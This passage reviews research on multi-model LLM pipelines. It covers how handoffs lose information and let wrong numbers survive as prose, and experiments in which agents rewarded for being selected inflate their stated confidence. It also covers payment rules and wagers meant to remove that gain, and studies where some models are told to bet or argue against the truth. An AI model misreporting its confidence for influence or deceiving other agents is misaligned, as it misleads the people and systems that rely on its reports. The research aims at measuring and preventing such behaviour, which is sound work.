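The ideal reader can do at least as well as the models. Whatever the models do, their final answer depends only on the evidence and on chance, so the ideal reader could follow the same steps, or use a better method if there is one. This limit applies whatever the models' goals, because strategic distortion is also a way of processing the evidence.

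The ideal reader must have everything that any stage finds. If the analyst in the launch chain looks up a competitor's price, the reader needs that price too. A model can therefore raise the limit by running a new search or test, but not by only rereading the handoff.

However, real models are not ideal readers. One may miss something that a second detects, so the theorem doesn't show that a single real model always beats a chain. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that more reasoning about the same evidence can improve a model's answers.

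They also calculate how much a chain loses when a handoff leaves something out. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is the average squared difference between the probability that the full evidence supports and the best estimate someone could make from the handoff alone. Suppose the researcher reports only "likely", and its evidence has an equal chance of supporting 0.90 or 0.70. The forecaster's best estimate is 0.80, which is off by 0.10 either way. Its expected score is therefore 0.01 worse than if it had read the evidence, even though neither model made a mistake.

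If each stage receives only the previous stage's message, no later stage can recover what an earlier handoff left out. Under the logarithmic score, the total loss equals the sum of the losses at each handoff. But a longer chain isn't necessarily worse, because a handoff that preserves the right probability adds no loss.

Ao and colleagues tested handoffs between models on 200 exam questions with four possible answers each. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7 percent correctly when it worked alone. In the chains, the first model wrote an analysis of the question without answering it, and each later model saw only the message before it. Accuracy fell to 41.2 percent with two stages, 43.5 percent with three and 22.5 percent with five, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 89.9 percent alone to 37.0 percent with three stages.

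Most real chains would lose far less than the one in this test, where the later models had only prose to work from and never saw the original question. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's sequence, every stage could see the question and the results from its tools.

On 50 of the questions, a three-stage chain got 75.2 percent right when the models passed on a probability for each option, compared with 58.1 percent when they passed on prose. This supports the theoretical case for numerical handoffs, but part of the improvement may have come from letting the first model answer. It stated its probabilities in the numerical version but was instructed not to answer in the prose version.

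The tests also support the prediction that new evidence helps more than extra processing. On questions about fictional things that no model could have learned about, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 percent. Access to Wikipedia didn't help on the exam questions, where accuracy was 87.2 percent with it and 90.7 percent without. The model had probably already learned most of the relevant facts.

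### How a wrong number becomes harder to catch

A handoff can also change the form of an error. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong numbers through a chain of four models that wrote financial reports. (A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model produces.) GPT-4o mini filled all four roles. The researcher extracted figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer turned these into a report, and the reviewer checked it for consistency. Only the researcher worked from the filings.

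Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions. They changed amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. None of the models had a reason to introduce or protect these errors.

In an example from the paper, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3 percent. The writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report because its argument is consistent.

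The misread order figure in the launch chain could likewise become harder to check with each handoff. If the researcher reports 30,000 advance orders instead of 3,000, the analyst might write that orders are six times last year's, and the forecaster might then cite "strong early demand". Anyone with the source can check the researcher's claim by looking up one number. Checking the analyst's claim also requires finding last year's figure and repeating the calculation. The forecaster's claim contains no number, so a checker must first work out which fact it rests on.

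After each stage, Singh and Pawar looked for the altered numbers in two ways. GPT-4o, without access to the sources, searched for suspicious claims, and a simple program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

| Text checked | GPT-4o found | Program found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
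| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection rates fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and the review made little difference. After the review, both methods missed 23.7 percent of the altered numbers, but some of these may no longer have been in the report. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, about 39 percent of the altered numbers had disappeared by the end. Detection rates therefore fell both because some errors became harder to spot and because others dropped out of the report.

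Plausible errors were hard to catch even before the figures were written up as prose. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's figures to four other models, which found between 71 and 98 percent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts. Qwen3.5, the best of the four, found 87 percent of all the altered numbers. Boeing's costs could easily have been 13 percent higher, so a model without the filing has no basis for flagging the wrong figure. A deliberate distortion of similar size would be just as hard to spot.

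Singh and Pawar then put an automatic check at each of the three handoffs in the Gemini chain. The check had the correct figures and attached a correction whenever it detected a wrong one. It missed 24.6 percent of the altered numbers at the first handoff, 48.3 percent at the second and 89.3 percent at the third. Singh and Pawar conclude that nearly 90 percent of errors cannot be recovered once they are part of a narrative.

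That conclusion is too strong, because each rate is a share of all 346 altered numbers, including those that had already disappeared from the text. Only about 25 percent remained at the third check, so by this measure even a perfect check would have missed 75 percent. If we count only the numbers still present, the three checks missed roughly 22, 26 and 57 percent. Prose did make errors harder to catch, but the third check still found more than two-fifths of those that remained.

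Singh and Pawar also multiply the three escape rates to predict what share of errors will survive all the checks. They predicted 10.6 percent, but 16.2 percent survived. They attribute the difference to numbers that changed format, such as through rounding. Multiplying also assumes that a number missed by one check has the usual chance of being caught by the next, which was far from true. The first check missed 24.6 percent of the altered numbers, and the other two lowered that figure by only 1.5 percentage points.

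*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it multiplies the reliabilities of a chain's stages to get the reliability of the whole chain. If four stages are each right 95 percent of the time and fail independently, the chain works 81 percent of the time. If the stages tend to fail on the same questions, the chain does better, because fewer questions are affected. But a second check is then less useful, since it tends to miss what the first one missed.

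### When later models correct earlier ones

Later models can also repair errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Every model saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The researchers split each answer into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support. The scores combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment.

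In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy fell only from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers also tracked claims from one answer to the next.

| What the next model did | First handoff | Second handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Made a false claim less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept a false claim | 24.7% | 17.9% |
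| Made a false claim worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted a claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Damaged or removed a true claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed a claim's meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Corrections were far more common than amplified errors. But part of the improvement came from deleting claims, which lowers the hallucination score even if it makes the answer less informative.

The order of the models makes the main result hard to interpret. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The last answers may have scored better because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims rather than because it corrected the others.

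A smaller comparison that varied the order gives better evidence. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last and 0.42 when it went first, so reading the earlier answers seems to have helped it. Its factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions. The loss of accuracy in the main experiment may therefore have come from putting Llama last rather than from the number of handoffs.

These models corrected each other more readily than those in the financial chain, probably because they could check more themselves. They could use their own knowledge of photosynthesis, whereas the financial reviewer, without a filing, couldn't know that one plausible cost figure was wrong. In the launch chain, the forecaster might correct a false claim about how air purifiers work, but it couldn't correct the number of advance orders without another source. Jamshidi and colleagues also found that a single model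 with retrieved documents was more factually accurate than the chain, which fits Ao and colleagues' argument that new evidence is what raises the limit.

### Honest estimates that contradict each other

A system of models can produce an impossible set of probabilities even if each model's estimates are reasonable on their own. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of one model that puts a Republican victory at 0.6 and another that puts a Democratic victory at 0.6. These add up to 1.2, but the total can't exceed 1 if only one party can win.

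In one test, a planner used four specialists to forecast which kind of US AI startup would have the largest initial public offering in 2026. The options were infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else. Each specialist received only a yes-or-no question about its own category. Exactly one category had to win, but the four probabilities added up to 2.50.

Kotawala analyzes systems that give each question to one specialist and collect the answers without adjusting them. Kotawala proves that specialists whose own answers are coherent can contradict each other if, and only if, a logical rule links one specialist's questions to another's.

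Averaging avoids the problem if every specialist answers every question, because when each specialist's probabilities add up to 1, so do their averages. But with four specialists, this takes four times as many answers, and avoiding that extra work is a common reason for dividing up the questions.

Kotawala tested four language models on 1,876 groups of linked questions. The combined answers were incoherent in 33 to 94 percent of groups, depending on how the questions were linked. The workshop abstract of *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* reports that stronger models didn't remove the problem, with incoherence in 97.8 percent of 268 bets for a set of frontier models. Providing search results, telling the models how the outcomes were related, and asking another model to reconcile the answers all failed in some cases or made the problem worse. Telling specialists about the link reduced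 the contradictions but didn't eliminate them.

A simple calculation can remove these inconsistencies by replacing the reported probabilities with the closest set that obeys the rule linking the questions. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, this usually means shifting each estimate by the same amount, so 0.6 and 0.6 become 0.5 and 0.5. As long as the rule holds, the expected total Brier score across the linked questions improves by at least the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.02 in this example.

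The repaired estimates are coherent but not necessarily accurate. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the repair makes the first estimate worse and the second better. The repair also doesn't remove deliberate exaggeration. Suppose two specialists each estimate a probability of 0.5 for their own outcome, but one reports 0.9 to promote its outcome. The reports add up to 1.4, so the repair subtracts 0.2 from each and leaves 0.7 and 0.3. The specialist that exaggerated keeps half of its increase, while the honest specialist's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

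A total above 1 does not by itself show that specialists are promoting their own categories, because Kotawala's specialists had no reason to do that and still produced a total as high as 2.50. A developer who suspects exaggeration could ask the same specialists the same questions with and without a stake in the answer. Only the difference between the two totals would be a sign of strategy.

### Checking handoffs without judging motives

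Comparing a number with its source detects lies as easily as mistakes, so a developer can start with this check without knowing why a model might be wrong. In the Gemini chain, correcting errors at every handoff reduced the share of altered numbers in the final report from 60.7 to 16.2 percent. A check after the last model left 58.4 percent altered. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method.

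The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. A final check that could send the report back might have done much better. The early checks also used the correct figures, which a developer would have only where a program can look them up in a reliable source. But a developer with such a source has good reason to check the researcher's figures before other models build on them.

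In 87 of 266 cases, the next model applied only part of a correction, removing the wrong number without putting in the right one. A language model that judged the reports' internal consistency gave the corrected reports 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those with only a final check. It had no access to the facts, so a fluent report with a wrong figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. A developer who used that score to choose between chains would pick the one with only a final check, which is the worse choice.

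When there is no reference to check against, other models can partly substitute for one. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents SeqCV, a system that works through subtasks in order and checks each short piece of output before using it. SeqCV keeps a piece only if several different language models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the piece and breaks the subtask into smaller parts. Yao and colleagues report accuracy up to 30 percent higher than that of existing systems on reasoning and coordination tasks.

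In the launch chain, this method could catch an arithmetic mistake by the analyst, since other models can repeat the calculation. It works less well for evidence that only one model has seen. If only the forecaster has found the rival's price cut, the other models can't confirm it unless they also receive the source, so the system might discard a true and important fact. Models with similar training may also agree on the same mistake.

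Checking every step takes time and money. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that checks only selected steps. The system lets later models start work before a check finishes, and undoes their work if the check fails.

Ao and colleagues derive a rule that sends a case to human review when the expected loss from acting on the chain's estimate exceeds the expected loss from review, including its cost and delay. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.25 for an estimate of 0.50 and 0.09 for an estimate of 0.90. If the expected loss from review is 0.15, only the first case should go to a person. Disagreement among the models or a long discussion isn't enough to justify review if the evidence still supports a confident answer.

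This rule depends on the estimate being reported honestly, whereas a comparison with the source does not. If the analyst believes 0.50 but gets the chain to report 0.90, the case will go through without review.

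## Experiments on models rewarded for being selected

The honest models in the previous section had nothing to gain from a misleading handoff. Zhou and colleagues gave models a reason to mislead by using the models' stated confidence to decide whose work the next stage would read. They then compared each model's confidence with and without that reward.

### Six agents and two places

The main experiment used 200 web-search questions. For each question, six agents found material that might help to answer it, and each stated the probability that its own material was relevant. The system passed on the material from the two agents that stated the highest probabilities. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two each on the small models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

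Zhou and colleagues first recorded each agent's confidence and froze it, along with the material and the evidence, so that an agent couldn't become more confident by finding something better. They then asked the same model for a final figure under three conditions. In the neutral condition, they asked again. In the second, the agent gained only from being selected. In the third, it gained from being selected and also received a Brier score.

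### Why a proper score leaves room for lies

Suppose the launch chain has six analysts. Each finds one document for the forecaster, and the system forwards the two documents with the highest stated probability of being relevant. An analyst that exaggerates by d makes its expected Brier score worse by d², which costs it η × d² if η is the weight on the score. If the exaggeration wins a place worth b, the lie therefore pays whenever

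d < √(b ÷ η)

With b at 0.04 and η at 1, the limit is 0.20. Suppose an analyst's own estimate is 0.60 and the rival in second place reports 0.72. By reporting 0.73, the analyst loses 0.13², or 0.0169, but gains 0.0231 overall. The forecaster then misses a document that was more likely to be relevant. An analyst whose own estimate is 0.50 would have to exaggerate by 0.23 and lose 0.0529, so it does better by reporting its own estimate.

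Quadrupling η only halves the limit, to 0.10. The calculation also assumes the rivals' reports are fixed. If they exaggerate too, the cutoff rises, and an analyst can lie and still not be selected.

### What the agents reported

The table shows the results when agents had no help with the arithmetic. The last column covers agents whose first estimate was below the cutoff.

| Condition | Change in average confidence, compared with neutral | Average distance from first estimate | Crossed the cutoff |
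|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

Both increases are well beyond what chance would explain. The 95 percent interval is 0.196 to 0.249 for the first and 0.053 to 0.088 for the second.

However, the third condition doesn't test the prediction about small lies near the cutoff. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so the limit on profitable exaggeration was also 1, and any lie that won a place was worth telling. An agent that knew the cutoff and maximized its payoff would have crossed it. Nearly half of the agents did not, so the score restrained them more than the payoffs justified.

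Models may lie less than the theory predicts because they miscalculate the payoff. Arghal and colleagues studied gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, in their game where a model earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. When the theory predicts that the model should claim high confidence on every hard task, it did so 72 percent of the time. On average, it estimated a 0.68 probability that the user would accept such a claim, although the user was certain to accept. Its choices nearly always matched its own payoff estimates, so it held back largely because it underestimated what a lie would earn.

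### Adding a payoff calculator

Zhou and colleagues then gave each agent a tool that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report. The tool didn't mark the best one, and the agent still chose what to submit. With selection and a Brier score, 75.3 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6 percent without the tool. The tool may have made agents less honest by improving their arithmetic, but in this version they also saw their rivals' reports, which would have shown them how far they had to go.

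The researchers used the same tool to test two reward rules meant to remove the gain from lying. Compensated scoring, which applies Boutilier's theory, deducts the benefit of selection and leaves only the proper score. Zhou and colleagues' own rule, audited pivot scoring, keeps the deduction and the score but adds a bonus for a selected agent if a later check finds its material relevant. It also subtracts the value that the agent's selection took from the other agents, as judged by their reports.

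In the launch example, each of the two places counts as 1. If the system selects the document of the analyst that believes the probability is 0.60, that analyst expects a credit of 0.60 and incurs a charge of 0.72, the probability stated in the document it displaces. The table shows what the analyst gains or loses by reporting 0.73 instead of 0.60.

| Payment rule | Selection benefit after any deduction | Brier score | Credit minus charge | Total |
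|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and Brier score | +0.04 | −0.0169 | – | +0.0231 |
| Compensated scoring | 0 | −0.0169 | – | −0.0169 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0 | −0.0169 | −0.12 | −0.1369 |

The charge depends on the displaced rival's report, not the analyst's own, so the analyst gains from a place only if its document is more likely to be relevant than the rival's. The Brier score is still necessary because, without it, every report that led to the same selection would earn the same reward.

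With the calculator, both rules removed most of the distortion.

| Payment rule | Average distance from first estimate | Crossed the cutoff | Ranking matched first estimates | Chose a best-paying report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Compensated scoring kept reports closer to the first estimates and more often selected the same agents in the same order. Audited pivot scoring had fewer crossings. But neither result is strong evidence of how well the models understood the rules. The tool calculated payoffs from the agent's first estimate, so under either rule that estimate had the highest payoff in the list, and an agent only had to find the largest number.

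Audited pivot scoring also produced slightly more accurate reports, with a Brier score of 0.403 compared with 0.412. This isn't evidence of greater honesty, because the first estimates were so inaccurate that an agent could improve its accuracy by straying from its own. They scored about 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always saying 0.50. The DeepSeek agents' estimates were good, at 0.138, but those of the two Qwen models scored 0.575 and 0.528, and honest reports from those models would contain the same errors.

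### How much strategic agents could cost

To estimate the harm from fully strategic agents, Zhou and colleagues replaced the models' final choices with software that always submitted the report with the highest reward. On the web questions, the quality of the selected documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.328 with selection and a Brier score and 0.452 with audited pivot scoring. The second figure was almost the same as when the system used the first estimates directly.

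In a second test, six specialist agents diagnosed faults in 50 databases, and the system selected two diagnoses to forward. Selection succeeded 62.7 percent of the time when the agents' reward combined being selected with a Brier score, and 90.7 percent of the time with audited pivot scoring. Compensated scoring selected the same diagnoses as audited pivot scoring when the software could calculate payoffs exactly.

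The software altered the DeepSeek agents' web reports the most, by 0.67 on average, compared with about 0.20 for the Qwen agents. If an agent correctly gives its material a low probability, its report must rise further to exceed an overconfident rival's. Better calibration therefore doesn't remove the problem. When the agents first revised their estimates through a method called collaborative calibration, their Brier score improved from 0.414 to 0.198, but the software still moved the revised estimates by 0.22 on average when it was rewarded for both selection and Brier score.

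### A misjudged benefit and rare audits

Both payment rules depend on the developer knowing how much selection is worth. Suppose the true benefit in the launch example is 0.042 and the developer deducts 0.040, an error of about 5 percent. Under compensated scoring, the remaining benefit of 0.002 is enough for an analyst to gain by exaggerating by up to 0.045 to win a place. Under audited pivot scoring, it gains only if its belief is within about 0.002 of the rival's report. If the developer deducts too much, an analyst just above the cutoff does better by understating its confidence and losing its place.

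In the software test, both rules always reproduced the original ranking when the deduction was exact. With a 5 percent error in the deduction, audited pivot scoring reproduced the ranking 46.5 percent of the time and compensated scoring about 15 percent. The benefit was much larger than in the launch example, so the same percentage error left more to gain.

Audited pivot scoring was also less sensitive to random errors in the payoff calculation. With errors typically around 0.05, the software changed the selection in 11.2 percent of cases, compared with 18.6 percent under compensated scoring. A developer could get similar protection from compensated scoring by giving the Brier score about eight times as much weight. When language models made the choice, however, compensated scoring preserved the ranking more often. The models' mistakes may not resemble random errors, so the simulated advantage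 is a weak reason to prefer the more complicated rule.

Checking outcomes is expensive, so the system audits each agent only with some probability and divides an audited agent's score and credit by that probability. With a 10 percent audit rate, they count ten times over. Average payoffs stay the same, and so does the best report for an agent that cares only about the average. But at the 10 percent rate, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing on the web questions and 30 times as high on the database faults, and the system audited nobody in more than half of the rounds.

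The researchers kept the reports fixed while they varied the audit rate, so they did not test how a language model would respond to long runs without an audit. The audits must also include agents that weren't selected, so in the launch chain someone would have to judge documents that the forecaster never read.

### Is the first answer a belief?

The experiment treats an agent's first answer as its private belief, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy. Asking again without any reward changed the answer by 0.185 on average, so a gap of that size in a single report is not evidence of strategy. The evidence for strategy comes from comparing conditions that used the same frozen material and had the same source of noise.

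A model may also reach different beliefs from the same evidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. If the first and second answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment followed different reasoning, they could differ even with no reward at stake.

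Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, examined the more basic question of whether a model's stated probability is related to what it does. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked the same model to diagnose the patient. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows, the diagnosis should not help predict who is ill once the probability is known. For example, a model might give two groups of patients a probability of 0.30 but diagnose the condition only in the first group. If more people in the first group turn out to be ill, the model used information in its diagnoses that its stated probability left out.

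Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the failures were mostly small, and knowing the diagnosis reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5 or 6 percent on average, compared with 15 percent for Llama. In most combinations, though, a higher stated probability made the model more inclined to diagnose the condition.

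A dishonest model could pass both tests. For example, adding 0.10 to every probability would keep the cases in the same order and preserve the information in each number. A selection benefit encourages this kind of distortion.

Smolin and Wilder's approach could detect a model that reports a different probability from the one it believes. They asked for 16 responses to each case, including decisions with a stated threshold, such as ordering a kidney test if the probability of disease is above one-third. If a model follows that instruction using its real belief but adds 0.10 to the probability it reports, it will appear to start ordering the test at 0.43 instead of 0.33. In their data, the strongest model switched decisions close to the instructed thresholds, while weaker models strayed further and often changed their threshold when the same choice was presented as a bet.

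The strongest models' single stated probabilities were also good measures of belief. They provided more than 90 percent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses combined. Weak models' probabilities were much less informative. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) also suggests caution about weak models. In games with hidden information, the actions of a Qwen and a Mistral model agreed with their stated beliefs only slightly more often than chance, and an OLMo model's actions agreed with its stated beliefs no more often than chance. Four of Zhou and colleagues' six agents were small Qwen models, so those four agents' first answers may be poor measures of belief.

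Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can estimate its beliefs without asking it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a method that decodes beliefs from internal representations and compares them with the model's actions. After the models reasoned, their actions fitted the decoded beliefs better, but the beliefs were less certain. The method could reveal when a model's report differs from its belief, provided the decoding is accurate.

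Arghal and colleagues avoided the problem by telling the model its chance of success, which was either 0.15 or 0.85. When the chance was 0.15, the model reported 0.85 in 56 percent of cases. It almost never understated a high chance.

Another version of the experiment used real mathematics questions, and the model had to estimate its own chances of answering correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it. The difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 outside the game to 0.139 inside it, so subtracting a fixed amount from every report would not have recovered the lost information.

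### Whether an untold model would do the same

Zhou and colleagues told their agents about the reward in the instructions and did not train them on it. The payoff was only a number in the experiment. The results therefore show that models pursue a selection benefit when a prompt presents it as their payoff. Arghal and colleagues went further, telling the model in its prompt that it was "STRATEGIC" and that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth. Changing the prompt's wording changed how often the model exaggerated, though the rate was high in every version they analysed.

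Whether models misreport their preferences can depend on whether the rules reward lying, though models don't always work out which lies would help. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares rules that pair agents with partners according to their stated preferences. The agents mostly told the truth under two rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Under two others that can reward lying, some agents misreported and got better partners, but under one of these rules misreporting often left them worse off.

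A model in a working chain may not know that its confidence affects whether a later stage reads its work. The closest evidence on such a model comes from the neutral condition, in which no agent crossed the cutoff. But many developers would tell the model about the selection rule without thinking of it as an incentive, for example by writing that the system will forward only the most confident answers. Training could also favour confident reports even if the prompt never mentions selection. A direct test would run the same chain with and without describing the selection rule to the models, and apply the rule both times.

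### Paying for influence with a wager

A developer can also separate a model's forecast from its bid for influence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose that each model submit a forecast and a wager. The system averages the forecasts, using the wagers as weights. After the outcome, each model receives

w × (own score − others' score − c × w)

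where w is its wager, c is a constant and a higher score is better. The model can't change the others' score, so for any positive wager its best forecast is its honest one. This remains true if it has revised its belief after seeing other forecasts.

The best wager is the model's expected advantage over the others divided by 2c, or zero if it expects no advantage. Suppose c is 0.5 and an analyst expects to beat the others' score by 0.10. Its best wager is 0.10, which earns 0.005 on average. On average, a wager of 0.20 earns nothing and one of 0.30 loses 0.015. Claiming too much influence therefore lowers the analyst's average payoff, and there is no cutoff where a tiny change in confidence gets the analyst a place.

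If a model's score is compared with the average of the others' individual scores, the model can sometimes profit without knowing anything about the outcome. Suppose two rivals with equal wagers forecast 0.9 and 0.5. A forecast of 0.7 then beats their average Brier score by 0.04 whatever happens, so a small wager on it is certain to profit. Comparing the model's score with the score of the rivals' average forecast removes this guaranteed profit. But a model's payoff can then rise when a rival's forecast improves, which would not normally happen in a competition for accuracy. In either version, the system may pay out more than it takes in, but the maximum loss doesn't grow with the number of models.

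Luo and colleagues tested the idea on medical questions with eight copies of Aloe, a medical language model. Only one copy, chosen at random for each question, received a relevant research abstract. A simple average of the forecasts was right 67.2 percent of the time, while an average weighted by wager was right 87.1 percent of the time. A copy that always had the abstract would have been right 87.6 percent of the time.

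Another test shows why confidence can be a bad basis for selection even when every model is honest. Luo and colleagues invented forecasting questions on which good evidence often makes the correct forecast less certain. One of four copies of Gemma 2 received the evidence, and weighting by confidence favoured the other three. The combined forecast's divergence from the correct probabilities was 0.61 with weights based on confidence, compared with 0.26 with equal weights and 0.02 with wagers.

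In these tests, Luo and colleagues trained a small network for each language model to set the wager from the model's internal state, so no model chose its own wager. They took the forecasts from the probabilities each model assigned to the answers. The tests therefore measure how well wagers identify the better-informed model, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested whether models misreport for a reward.

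The guarantee of honesty also assumes that the payout is a model's only incentive. If influence is worth an extra 0.05 to the analyst for each unit it wagers, its best wager rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Its forecast stays honest because its influence depends only on the wager. But if the product team has instructed it to get the launch approved, it also has a reason to distort the forecast, and a larger wager gives that distortion more weight.

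## Experiments on models told to mislead or steer others

Zhou and colleagues gave models a reason to exaggerate and let them decide whether to do it. Other researchers have told some models to mislead the rest. These experiments show how much damage a misleading model could do and whether other models would detect the deception, but they can't measure how often a model would mislead without being told to.

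### Betting against the truth

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared a market with a debate. Both used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B and questions with one true and one false answer. In the market, the copies traded one after another for three rounds under a logarithmic market scoring rule. Honest copies were told to find the truth and bet on it. Misleading copies were told to find the truth and bet against it or, in the debate, to argue for the other answer.

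| Misleading copies out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

One honest copy working alone got 70.2 percent right, and guessing would get 50 percent. Debate did better with few misleaders and the market did better with many, but the difference is clear only in the last row, since the 95 percent intervals overlap in the others. Begin and colleagues also report that a market with no misleaders was 67.6 percent accurate, with the same margin of error, so it is unclear whether a single misleader harmed the market.

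### What it costs to move a price

A debater can repeat a false argument on every question without giving anything up, but a trader has to pay. Suppose the correct answer has a price of p, and a misleading trader buys shares in the wrong answer until that price falls to p′. The shares cost

b × ln(p ÷ p′)

where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. In this experiment, b was 100 and each copy started with $100. Pushing the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.40 costs $22, from 0.20 to 0.10 costs $69, and from 0.10 to 0.01 costs $230. The price therefore becomes harder to move as the wrong answer nears certainty. The trader loses the whole amount when the correct answer pays out.

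By Begin and colleagues' own formula, lowering the price of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.50 costs $59, and lowering it from 0.99 costs only $68. Any copy could afford either at the start, which contradicts their argument that overturning a confident consensus would take a prohibitive amount of money. Raising the price from 0.50 back to 0.90 costs $161 up front, more than any honest copy has at the start, although it then brings a profit of $59.

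The market probably gave protection because copies kept their winnings and losses throughout a trial of 50 questions. Those that bet on wrong answers had less to spend on later ones. In the debate, a copy that had argued for 20 false answers had as much influence on the next question as one that had always been right.

In another version, software blocked a misleader's bet whenever the correct answer's price was above 0.65. With eight misleaders, market accuracy rose from 55 to 77 percent. Begin and colleagues describe the misleaders as deterring themselves, but the model didn't choose to hold back. Because the rule depended on knowing the correct answer, it protected prices that were right while leaving wrong ones open to change. That may be why this market did better than one with only honest copies.

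### Ten copies, 1.4 forecasters

Adding honest copies did not make the market more accurate. With 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies, it got between 66 and 70 percent of questions right, about the same as one copy alone. The copies tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two honest copies' errors was 0.70. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

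N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and so would a thousand, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the odds start even, each of ten copies is right two times in three, and all ten predict that the air purifier launch will succeed. If their errors were independent, the odds of success would be 1,024 to 1. Counting the ten copies as 1.4 independent forecasters gives odds of about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.72. This second estimate is only a rough guide, because the formula behind the 1.4 describes how much averaging reduces error, not how to combine verdicts.

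Using different models helps, since their errors had a correlation of 0.40, at which ten forecasters would be worth 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The questions focus on common misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they would on other subjects.

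Training seems to be one cause. In direct preference optimization, developers train a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely. This raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version of the model Tulu 3, while accuracy rose from 68 to 78 percent. So training can make each copy more accurate and still make agreement between copies less informative.

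The misleaders followed their instructions inconsistently. If each had reversed the answer that an honest copy would give, its errors would have correlated at about −0.70 with honest copies' errors. The actual correlation was −0.33. A more capable model might do more damage in either design.

### Steering without a false statement

A model can also mislead by controlling how clear the evidence is. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a planner to the herding model. Each buyer receives a private signal, in the form of a message, and chooses whether to buy a product. The planner sets each message's precision, the probability that it points to the truth, and incurs a penalty for moving it away from a baseline. The planner can't lie or select which messages to send, and doesn't know whether the product is good. In the theory, buyers know the precision of every message.

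A planner that wants buyers to choose correctly never gains by making their messages less precise. When opinion is evenly divided, the planner pays for perfectly clear messages if it can afford them. When opinion leans one way, the planner may pay just enough to keep buyers following their own messages, so that their decisions still inform later buyers, but it stops paying once opinion is strong.

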